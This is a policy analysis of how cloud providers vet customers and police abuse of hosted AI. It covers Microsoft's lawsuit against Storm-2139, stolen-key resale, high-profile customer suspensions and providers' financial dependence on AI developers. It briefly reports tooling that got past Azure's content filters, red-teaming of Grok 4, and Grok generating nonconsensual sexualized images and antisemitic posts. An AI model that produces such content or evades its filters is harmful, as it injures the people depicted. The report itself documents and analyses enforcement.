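Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out of their proposal. They expected a few customers to use enormous amounts of computing power and many to fall far below the threshold, so providers would rarely have to deal with borderline cases. This division works well for training, but some of the most dangerous inference customers, like the gang, may also fall far below the threshold.

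Lowering the threshold to cover everyone would be expensive but possible, because a provider needs to check each account only once, not at every request. If a provider had a million customers and each check took an employee 20 minutes, the checks would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for some 170 people, which a hyperscaler could afford.

It is harder to identify the people using the model, who often aren't the account holders. In the insurer example, AWS could verify the insurer's directors and owners and still know nothing about the policyholder typing a question. If each of the million customers had a thousand end users, checking them all in the same way would take 170,000 people. In practice the customers would have to do the checks, and many have good reasons not to ask for a passport before answering a routine question.

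Providers could instead base the checks on what a model can do. KYC doesn't have to depend on computing thresholds, according to a RAND analysis cited by Ansari, and the restrictions on Mythos are already based on its capabilities. A few prompts to a model that can break into computer networks may deserve more scrutiny than a billion prompts to a customer-service chatbot. This approach works on a marketplace, where the provider knows which model it is serving. A provider that rents out GPUs usually doesn't know which model is running on them, so it would have to check everyone who rents powerful chips or accept missing people like the gang.

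Even light checks would force the gang to find a false identity or a willing front company, and another one after each suspension. Egan and Heim suggested a two-tier system, with brief checks for all infrastructure customers under the 2021 order and full investigations for the largest. The brief checks would probably stop careless criminals more often than well-funded ones.

### Privacy, cost and competition

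Egan and Heim argue that providers could protect privacy because they wouldn't need to look at a customer's code or data. The order already includes the chip-hours and the layout of the rented machines. This is persuasive about code and data, but identity checks also collect sensitive information. Asking for directors' home addresses is reasonable when a company spends $50 million on training, but it would be much harder on a human rights group that rents one server, particularly if hackers or a hostile government later obtained the records.

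The cost objection also depends on how many customers the rules cover. Banking is the usual example of expensive compliance. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They argue that their own scheme would cost far less because it would affect only a few customers of large, wealthy providers. That argument doesn't apply to a scheme broad enough to include the gang, which would be a greater financial burden for small GPU-rental companies than for AWS.

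Customers who dislike the checks might also move to providers in countries without them. Egan and Heim acknowledged that if only the United States required the checks, American cloud companies could become less attractive and the country's lead in computing and AI could erode over time. For the same reason, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that renting chips has an advantage over exporting them, because a provider can shut off a rental at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. They preferred to restrict only large-scale use by companies on the US government's Entity List, which names organizations subject to special export restrictions.

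The November rule goes further by covering every company headquartered in the listed countries, though BIS will judge license applications case by case. It also partly addresses the worry that customers will move abroad, because it applies to American chips in foreign data centers. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales. That leverage will last only as long as foreign data centers need American chips, and some Chinese customers may respond by using Chinese chips.

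Even if the law requires cloud providers to identify their customers, they may do little until regulators enforce it. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators barely enforced reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports from banks rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

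## What have cloud providers done against people who abuse hosted AI?

Cloud providers rarely publicize a suspension, but Microsoft has publicized its action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which got into Azure's AI services with stolen customer credentials and sold the access to others. Identity checks on new customers would not have stopped the group, because it signed in as companies that already had accounts. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and the court filings and its own posts describe in unusual detail how a cloud provider fights abuse of a hosted model.

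### From a stolen key to a lawsuit

In late July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's API key to make sexualized images of celebrities. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software uses in place of a password. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, as Microsoft recounted in May 2025. Azure customers had left these keys exposed on a public platform.

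Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the software, providers, who adapted it and sold access, and users, who made images with it. The software sent users' requests to Azure using the stolen keys and helped users get around the content filters. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. Three of the seven users Microsoft sued apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so they may just have wanted cheap access.

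Microsoft stopped this wave of abuse without a court order. According to the complaint, the group used the stolen keys until at least September 17, 2024, and would have continued if Microsoft had not canceled and replaced them. Microsoft also changed its filters to block the tricks that had gotten past them. But it expected the group to return as soon as they found more keys.

In December, Microsoft therefore filed a complaint against ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It filed under seal, which keeps defendants from learning about a case and moving their website before the court can act. The judge issued a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant before the defendants have a chance to respond. Microsoft used the order to seize a website the group depended on. The filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does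 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

The amended complaint makes seven legal claims:

- The defendants broke into protected computers, violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- They bypassed the technical locks on Microsoft's copyrighted software, and they supplied tools for doing so. These are separate claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.
- They spread images that falsely named Microsoft as the source, violating trademark law.
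- They ran a continuing criminal enterprise, violating the federal racketeering law known as RICO.
- They trespassed on Microsoft's computers and interfered with its customers' contracts, violating Virginia law.

The trademark claim is based on hidden data that Microsoft attaches to AI-generated images to record where they came from. Investigators also used this data to help trace many of the images to Azure.

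Microsoft asked for damages as well as an order to stop. On each copyright claim, it sought $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million for 2,500 violations. RICO would also allow it to recover three times its losses. Microsoft is unlikely to collect much in damages from people in Iran or Vietnam, so the court's orders probably matter more.

### Naming the defendants

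Unsealing the case helped the investigation. Members of the group speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One anonymous sender claimed that a relay had more than 3,500 users, which Microsoft has not confirmed. Other people posted the lawyers' names, photographs and personal details online.

On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also traced two other suspected toolmakers to Austria and Illinois. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to sue again. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer suspects to police in the United States and abroad.

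The case does not appear to have reached a final judgment by early December 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of its legal actions up to June 2026, mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases but none in this one. The defendants have lost a website and a supply of keys, and four of them have been publicly identified, but there is no public sign that any of them has paid damages or gone to prison.

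### What the court added

Microsoft could already cancel keys, close accounts and change its filters, but it couldn't control the parts of the operation that ran on other companies' services. The group saved its images to an AWS server in Virginia and sent traffic through the network company Cloudflare. One defendant also appeared to have stolen Google credentials, which only Google could cancel.

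| Aim | What Microsoft could do alone | What the court could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the use of stolen Azure keys | Cancel and replace them | Nothing |
| Take down the group's website | Ask the companies behind it to act | Control of the website's address |
| Identify the operators | Search its own records and public posts | An early chance to demand records from other companies |
| Preserve evidence | Save its own logs | Preservation of evidence on other companies' servers |
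| Keep the group from returning | Improve its filters and watch for stolen keys | An injunction, which makes a return a violation of a court order |

Seizing a website's address can work even when its operator lives abroad. The registries that keep the master lists of .org and .net addresses both operate from Reston, Virginia, so a federal court in the state can order them to transfer an address to Microsoft. Microsoft can then send the site's visitors to a "sinkhole", its own server, which records their attempts to connect. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft did this to Storm-2139's site, and that the court also let it demand evidence sooner than usual.

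Some takedowns may not need a court order. Microsoft had a code repository taken offline from GitHub, which it owns, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. A provider that owns several parts of the internet's infrastructure can do more on its own than a small GPU-rental company.

A judge may find a provider's own powers insufficient, as a later case shows. In May 2026, a New York court ruled in a case about a group that sold certificates for disguising malware as legitimate software. Two defendants had opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts with Microsoft to get the certificates. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the business continued. According to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026), the court treated this failure as a reason to let Microsoft seize the group's domain and to preserve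 the group's virtual machines, which another company hosted. The group had used shell companies and forged government IDs to pass identity checks, a risk from determined criminals noted in the previous section.

A court order can also last much longer than the emergency that led to it. Defendants in these cases often never appear, so the court can rule against them by default. In an earlier Microsoft suit, recorded in Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, a judge issued a preliminary injunction in March 2020 and later made it permanent through a default judgment. In some cases a court-appointed monitor oversees the injunction, which lets Microsoft take down new websites quickly. In a case against Chinese state-linked hackers, the monitor served until June 2025, three and a half years after Microsoft announced the original seizure.

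Lawsuits are too slow to be the main defense against a stolen key. Microsoft took nearly five months to sue after the first alert about Storm-2139, but it can revoke a key within minutes.

### Did similar actions work?

The Storm-2139 case was Microsoft's first lawsuit aimed at stopping people from creating harmful AI content. Microsoft has used the same approach against many other criminal services, some of which used AI or helped criminals who did.

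| Service and year of action | What it sold | What Microsoft did | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1152 (2023) | Fraudulent Microsoft accounts | Seized its websites | Defendants in Vietnam opened a new site, which Microsoft seized in 2024 |
| Fake ONNX (2024) | Kits for stealing passwords | Seized 240 domains | An Egyptian court sentenced members to two to three years in prison |
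| Storm-2139 (2024) | Access to Azure's AI services | Canceled keys and seized a website | Four named; no arrests reported |
| RaccoonO365 (2025) | Password-stealing kits, later with an AI-powered service | Seized 338 domains | Police made arrests in Nigeria |
| RedVDS (January 2026) | Cheap virtual desktops for fraud | Took down its marketplaces and customer portals | No arrests reported |
| EvilTokens (September 2026) | AI tools for taking over accounts and committing fraud | Seized 50 websites | British police arrested two men, who are on bail |

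These cases suggest that police can reach suspects abroad when the suspects' governments cooperate. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes Microsoft working directly with London's Metropolitan Police. By contrast, Storm-2139's alleged toolmaker in Iran has little reason to fear an American arrest warrant. EvilTokens charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month, and its AI tools searched stolen inboxes for ways to make money. TechSpot's *Microsoft takes down EvilTokens service that used AI to turn stolen inboxes* (2026) reports the number of websites seized.

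A service can come back quickly after a seizure, as Storm-1152 did. Its operators rebuilt their market at a new address despite the first injunction, according to Cahill (2024), the law firm that won Microsoft a second one in July 2024. The original seizure may still have been worthwhile. By Microsoft's own estimate, its legal action and better detection together cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, although the group had already created some 750 million accounts.

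There is no comparable figure for Storm-2139. Microsoft points to the group's infighting as evidence that the lawsuit worked, but frightened criminals may change their names and start again. A better measure would be the number of stolen keys in use before and after the seizure, which Microsoft has not published.

Google has used similar legal tools, though not against the theft of hosted AI. In 2025 it won an injunction against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than ten million hijacked devices. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York shows that Google relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and RICO, as Microsoft did. *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines* (Cawley, 2026) reports a joint action by the two companies in September 2026. Their cooperation is encouraging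 because criminals can spread their work across several clouds. Amazon does not appear to have brought a similar public case over stolen access to Bedrock.

Providers sometimes publish enforcement counts. After an October 2026 action against phishing services, Radar Digital's *Microsoft combats phishing network with 1 billion messages* (2026) reported more than 20,000 closed accounts and 100,000 blocked domains. But those services sent fraudulent messages and did not sell access to AI models. Without equivalent counts for hosted AI, outsiders can't tell how many groups like Storm-2139 there were.

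### Stolen access is still for sale

The wider trade survived. Security researchers call the hijacking of a company's access to large language models "LLMjacking". Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the victims used several cloud providers and AI services, and included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

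Some victims were fraudulently charged more than $100,000 in a single day. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports that some bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. One reseller, Jet Night, charges roughly $60 a month for unlimited use, and Google suspects that its access comes from stolen keys. At that price, a seller would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover a $1 million computing bill. Thieves don't pay for the computing, so they can undercut any honest seller and still make a profit.

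People buy stolen AI access for hacking as well as for cheap chatbots. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs AI models with stolen keys. Its users get a capable model without an account in their own name, and their activity is logged under the innocent company whose key was stolen.

At $100,000 a day, each hour of delay costs the victim about $4,200. Quotas can limit the damage while a provider investigates. If a model on Bedrock costs $5 per million input tokens, a thief who used the full default quota of 2 million input tokens a minute would run up $14,400 a day in input charges, plus the cost of the output. A small business that never needs more than 20,000 input tokens a minute could ask for a quota at that level, which would cap input charges at $144 a day. The business would have less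 room to grow, but a sudden jump in use would be easier to notice.

### Who pays, and why Microsoft wanted to act

It isn't clear who ultimately paid for Storm-2139's images. Microsoft alleges that the thieves used up its customers' money and tokens. It later helped those customers improve their security, but it has not mentioned refunds in its public posts on the case. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for their end users' violations, but that clause may not settle who owes the money, because a thief is not an end user in the ordinary sense.

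Microsoft still had strong reasons to act. Its staff and outside lawyers spent months on the investigation, its name was attached to abusive images of celebrities, and its customers were losing money. Cutting off the thieves carried almost no commercial risk, because they had no contract to enforce and would bring no future business. Canceling a stolen key may briefly interrupt the real customer's software, but they will usually be grateful.

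Providers also have a financial incentive to tolerate the abuse, because they earn money from the thieves' use of their models if victims pay the fraudulent bills. But they would be foolish to rely on that income, since customers who receive a six-figure bill for someone else's prompts may dispute it or move to a competitor.

The legal claims also fit thieves better than customers. Someone who signs in with a stolen key is plainly accessing Microsoft's computers without permission, while a customer who made the same images with its own key would be violating Microsoft's rules but probably wouldn't be accessing its computers illegally. Microsoft could still sue that customer for breach of contract, and it might argue, as it did against Storm-2139, that evading a content filter violates copyright law. No defendant in that case is yet known to have contested the copyright argument.

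If the extortion gang from the earlier sections used a stolen key, Microsoft and the key's owner would both want to cut off its access. If the gang opened its own account and paid on time, no customer would complain about unexpected charges, and Microsoft would earn revenue from it every month. To stop the gang, Microsoft would have to notice the harm to people outside its business and give up a paying customer.

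## Have cloud providers cut off large or powerful customers?

Storm-2139 was a group of thieves, but cloud providers have also suspended paying customers, including a social network, an oil refiner and part of Israel's military. The table compares five cases. Only the Israeli case involved AI services, but all five help show what leads a provider to act against a customer that can fight back.

| Customer, provider and date | What prompted the suspension | Time from that event | Notice | What stopped | What happened next |
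|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, AWS (December 2010) | Publication of secret US diplomatic cables | About 3 days | None on public record | Website hosting | The site went back to its Swedish host |
| Parler, AWS (January 2021) | Violent posts and the attack on the US Capitol | 4 days after the attack | Several warnings, then about a day | All hosting | Parler sued and lost an early ruling; it returned with another host after about five weeks |
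| The International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Microsoft (by May 2025) | US sanctions | At most 14 weeks | Talks with the court from February | One person's account | The prosecutor moved to a Swiss email service |
| Nayara Energy, Microsoft (July 2025) | EU sanctions | About 10 days | None, according to Nayara | Email, Teams and access to data | Nayara sued; Microsoft restored service about two days after the cut-off |
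| An Israeli military unit, Microsoft (September 2025) | A newspaper report of mass surveillance | About 7 weeks | A few days before the public announcement | Some storage and AI services | The unit had reportedly already moved its data |

### WikiLeaks and Parler

AWS had stopped hosting WikiLeaks by December 1, 2010. WikiLeaks had moved its website to AWS after an attack knocked its usual host offline. It had begun publishing a cache of more than 250,000 US State Department documents, and Senator Joe Lieberman publicly criticized AWS for hosting them. AWS denied giving in to political pressure (Schwartz, 2010, *Amazon Responds to WikiLeaks Reports*).

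In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), AWS argued that WikiLeaks did not own or control the rights to the documents and that publishing them could injure people. The ownership argument was weak, because documents written by US officials generally have no copyright in the United States. The risk of injury was a better reason, and AWS needed no investigation to support it because anyone could read the cables. Given the timing, however, it is unclear whether AWS would have acted without the senator's criticism.

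WikiLeaks soon returned to its Swedish host, according to eWeek's *WikiLeaks No Longer on Amazon EC2, Returns to Swedish Hosting Service* (2010). A longer interruption followed when another company, which handled the site's web address, dropped WikiLeaks. The news agency AFP reported in *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) that the company did so because attacks on the site threatened other clients, and that WikiLeaks disappeared for several hours before returning at a Swiss address.

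Parler depended on AWS much more heavily. It reportedly had 15 million accounts, and it removed posts mainly in response to complaints. AWS told the company several times that Parler users were breaking its acceptable-use policy. Parler didn't deny this but said it was working on the problem, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*. After a crowd stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, AWS gave Parler about a day's notice and suspended it on January 10.

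Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore service. It argued that AWS had broken antitrust law by favoring Twitter, breached their contract by not allowing 30 days to fix the problem, and interfered with its business. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on January 21. She found that Parler was unlikely to win on the contract or on antitrust, and that it was "not a close call", according to a Reuters report reposted as The Westerner's *Parler loses bid to require Amazon to restore service* (2021). AWS did not have to allow 30 days, because it could suspend Parler immediately for a breach. Rothstein also rejected the idea that the public interest favored making AWS host violent content.

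The ruling dealt only with emergency relief, so Parler could continue its lawsuit. Rothstein didn't discuss AWS's argument that Section 230, the US law that protects internet companies from many claims over users' content, might block the antitrust claims. That left some of the hardest questions open, as Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* points out. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in state court instead.

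But emergency relief is often what a suspended customer needs most. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that Parler had said losing AWS would "kill" its business, and that when Rothstein ruled, it had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service. An AI developer in the same position might have a stronger public-interest argument if hospitals or banks relied on its model. It would still have to overcome the suspension clause, unless it had negotiated a better one.

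### When a government names the customer

Sanctions spare a provider most of the work of gathering evidence, because a government has already chosen the target. On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's services. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams without warning, according to Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025), and Nayara complained that it couldn't reach its own data even though it had paid for its licenses.

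Microsoft cut off Nayara's services on July 28, according to Rediff (2025), the same day the Delhi High Court asked Microsoft to respond to Nayara's lawsuit. Microsoft restored all the services at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the hearing. Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court never decided whether Microsoft could enforce European sanctions against a customer in India.

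The lawsuit may have persuaded Microsoft to restore service, but Microsoft was also discussing the matter with the EU. The sanctions themselves also caused Nayara problems beyond the lost email. The refinery had to cut production because it was running out of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

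The case of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, is harder to reconstruct. President Trump sanctioned Khan on February 6, 2025. In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton Mail (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" but said it had never suspended its services to the court.

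Both versions can be true, since Khan was one user and the court was the customer. The dispute is about who disconnected his account. In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told British members of parliament that the court had made the decision, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologized and asked the committee to correct this evidence. Milward's testimony therefore does not reliably show that the court acted on its own.

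Milward also explained that organizations can switch their own users' accounts on and off. A provider can therefore ask a customer to remove one person, much as AWS could ask the insurer in the earlier example to close one policyholder's login. The customer may have little choice if it fears losing the whole service, but Microsoft has not published what it told the court. By October 2025 the court was moving away from Microsoft's software. The University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) discusses this change.

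### How Microsoft investigated a customer without reading its files

Unlike the posts on Parler, the Israeli military's files on Azure were private. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Microsoft and an outside firm reviewed the matter, interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or had broken Microsoft's terms. The company cautioned that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

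On August 6, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

Microsoft and Covington examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, but did not open the military's files, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message to staff from Microsoft's president. Microsoft's records showed that Israel's defense ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of The Guardian's account.

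Microsoft then told the ministry that it was disabling certain subscriptions. It gave officials a chance to show that they had used the services within the rules, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft has not said what the officials replied.

This method can test an accusation, but it probably would not have uncovered the surveillance on its own. The unit stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried The Guardian's report. That is enough space for about 280 million hours of audio at ordinary telephone quality, which uses 8,000 bytes a second. Microsoft could not overlook an account that large, but the bill would look much the same if the customer were storing satellite images. Smith acknowledged that The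 Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy promises.

Microsoft's employees may have known more than its billing system recorded. The Guardian reported that Microsoft and Unit 8200 planned the move to Azure together after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. If so, the first review should have had a good chance of finding the project. But the first reviewers were mainly looking for evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people, and investigators learned from the later accusation which unit, data and country to look at.

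The suspension came too late to stop Unit 8200 from moving the recordings. They apparently left the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this.

The suspension was also narrow. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the military still had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft wouldn't tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another subscription, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. An Israeli security official said the decision did not damage the military's operations. The official had reason to play down the effect, but Hossam Nasr, a protest organizer whom Microsoft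 had fired, also thought the company had disabled only a small part of the service.

Microsoft withdrew services from a powerful state customer without any known government order. According to Lawfare, the episode is evidence that private companies can now use "kill switches" to limit government surveillance. But employees and investors had been pressing Microsoft to act, so a provider might not withdraw services from a customer that attracted less attention.

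Microsoft published its final report in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026). The company promised closer checks before signing contracts related to national security, further reviews when circumstances change, and better training on its rules. It had also opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. These are sensible responses to a case in which people supplied the crucial evidence, and they might also help with rented GPUs, but they would do little about a customer that Microsoft's staff never meet.

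### What did Grok's cloud hosts do?

The nearest AI case began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs. One researcher's 24-hour analysis in early January found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*). Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure* cites another estimate of three million images in 11 days.

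Microsoft had sold access to Grok 3 and a smaller version through its marketplace since May 2025. It hosted the models and billed customers itself, and the Azure versions had tighter restrictions than Grok on X, according to Slashdot's *xAI's Grok 3 Comes To Microsoft Azure*. Oracle began offering Grok to its cloud customers in June 2025. The Verge Today's *All's quiet on the xAI investor front* reports that Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Apple and AMD gave no comment when The Atlantic asked companies that supply infrastructure to xAI about the images. That list does not include Microsoft, whose position remains unclear.

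Campaigners concentrated on app stores. A coalition of 28 organizations asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from theirs (UltraViolet, *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations*), and three US senators made a similar request (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). There is no known comparable public demand to Grok's cloud hosts, and no public sign that any of them removed Grok or cut off xAI over the images.

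xAI itself imposed the restrictions. On January 9 it limited image generation on X to paying users, who could still create abusive images. On January 14 it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Grok's separate app and website were still producing nude images of real people the next day, according to Harrison Dupré. Legal action has also focused on Musk's companies. Two state attorneys general sued them on November 23, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

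Removing Grok from Azure would probably have stopped few of the images, because people were making them on X and on xAI's app and website. It would mainly have affected businesses using a more restricted version. Cutting off xAI's rented computers could have done more, but xAI could probably have kept Grok running at its own data center in Memphis, which *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) describes as holding hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

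The cloud companies could still have put commercial pressure on xAI by refusing to sell its models until it fixed the problem. They apparently didn't, which shows that cloud partners don't necessarily drop a developer over a scandal involving its own product. This is weaker evidence of what they would do if their own machines were generating the harmful images.

### Has a provider removed another developer's model as too dangerous?

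No cloud provider is publicly known to have removed another developer's model because the provider itself judged the model dangerous. Some removals may have gone unnoticed, since a provider can withdraw a model quietly and call it a routine retirement. A later section covers a different kind of case, from June 2026, in which Amazon's report on Fable 5 played a part.

Microsoft came closest to cutting off a large customer in the summer of 2025, when it limited access to Grok 4. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Microsoft spent that month red teaming Grok 4 (deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses). One source described some of the early results as "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft prepared a private preview for a small number of Foundry customers instead of offering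 the model to all of them, and released it more widely in late September.

Microsoft tested another developer's model, Grok 4, and delayed its release on Azure, apparently because of what it found. A delay is much easier than a removal, because few customers had built anything on Azure's version and Microsoft didn't have to break their software or give up revenue it was already earning.

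## What does a cloud provider lose by suspending an AI developer?

Delaying Grok 4 cost Microsoft little, but suspending OpenAI would put much more revenue at risk. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, as Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Microsoft's filings suggest that OpenAI supplies around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026).

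### Investments and commitments

The hyperscalers own stakes in the developers they host, and the developers have promised to buy computing power for years ahead. The last column of the table shows each provider's backlog, the money customers have contracted to pay for services they haven't yet received.

| Cloud provider | Investment in developers | Developers' commitments | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
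| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (December 2025); up to $5 billion in Anthropic (agreed November 2025) | OpenAI: an additional $250 billion (October 2025). Anthropic: $30 billion (November 2025) | $677 billion (September 2026) |
| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic (by November 2024) and up to $25 billion more (agreed April 2026); up to $50 billion in OpenAI (agreed February 2026) | Anthropic: over $100 billion in ten years (April 2026). OpenAI: $38 billion (November 2025), plus $100 billion in eight years (February 2026) | $578 billion (October 2026) |
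| Google | 14% of Anthropic (early 2025); up to $40 billion more (agreed April 2026) | Anthropic: reportedly $200 billion in five years (May 2026) | Over $460 billion (March 2026) |
| Oracle | No known stake | OpenAI: over $300 billion in about five years (September 2025) | $523 billion (November 2025) |

The 27% figure for Microsoft's stake comes from a filing summarized by Game Industry Library (2026), and new investors may have diluted the stake since. The $250 billion commitment is reported in 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The AWS backlog figure comes from a Chinese account of Amazon's October earnings call, 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

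Only Microsoft has given a direct figure for its dependence on one developer. In January 2026 its chief financial officer told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of a $625 billion backlog, or roughly $281 billion. For the other providers, dividing the developers' purchase commitments by the provider's backlog gives a rough upper estimate. Anthropic would account for about 43% of Google Cloud's backlog, OpenAI for about 57% of Oracle's, and the two together for about 41% of AWS's. The true shares may be lower, since some commitments may not yet count as backlog and the developers have already used part of what they promised to buy.

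Oracle has the most to lose. Its contract with OpenAI averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in the year to May 2025. Amazon is much larger, but it is also spending heavily because it expects demand to keep growing. AWS earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Even so, Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion. It expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centers, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

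A provider's investment in a developer can matter as much as its sales to that developer. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its investment in Anthropic, compared with AWS's operating income of $11.4 billion. If a suspension took $100 billion off OpenAI's valuation, a 27% stake would lose $27 billion on paper.

### What would a 30-day suspension cost Microsoft?

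Suppose Microsoft suspended all its dealings with OpenAI for 30 days of the 92-day quarter that ended in September 2026. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its total cloud revenue for that quarter at $63.9 billion:

$10 billion × (30 ÷ 92) ≈ $3.3 billion

$3.3 billion ÷ $63.9 billion ≈ 5%

This assumes that OpenAI's payments arrive evenly, that all of them stop, that OpenAI owes nothing for idle machines and that Microsoft can't rent those machines to anyone else. It also assumes that no other customer leaves.

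Some of these assumptions probably overstate the loss. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI includes a share of OpenAI's sales as well as payments for computing, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could keep making some of those sales from other clouds. Microsoft might also rent the machines to other customers, because demand for Azure exceeds supply, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. If it replaced half the lost revenue, the loss would fall to about $1.6 billion. But few customers would move a large AI system onto machines that they might have to give back within a month.

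The loss would be a larger share of Microsoft's profit than of its revenue. Microsoft would still have to pay for the chips and buildings, so nearly all of the missing $3.3 billion would come out of its operating income, cutting that quarter's $45.9 billion by about 7%. This would upset investors, but Microsoft could easily survive it.

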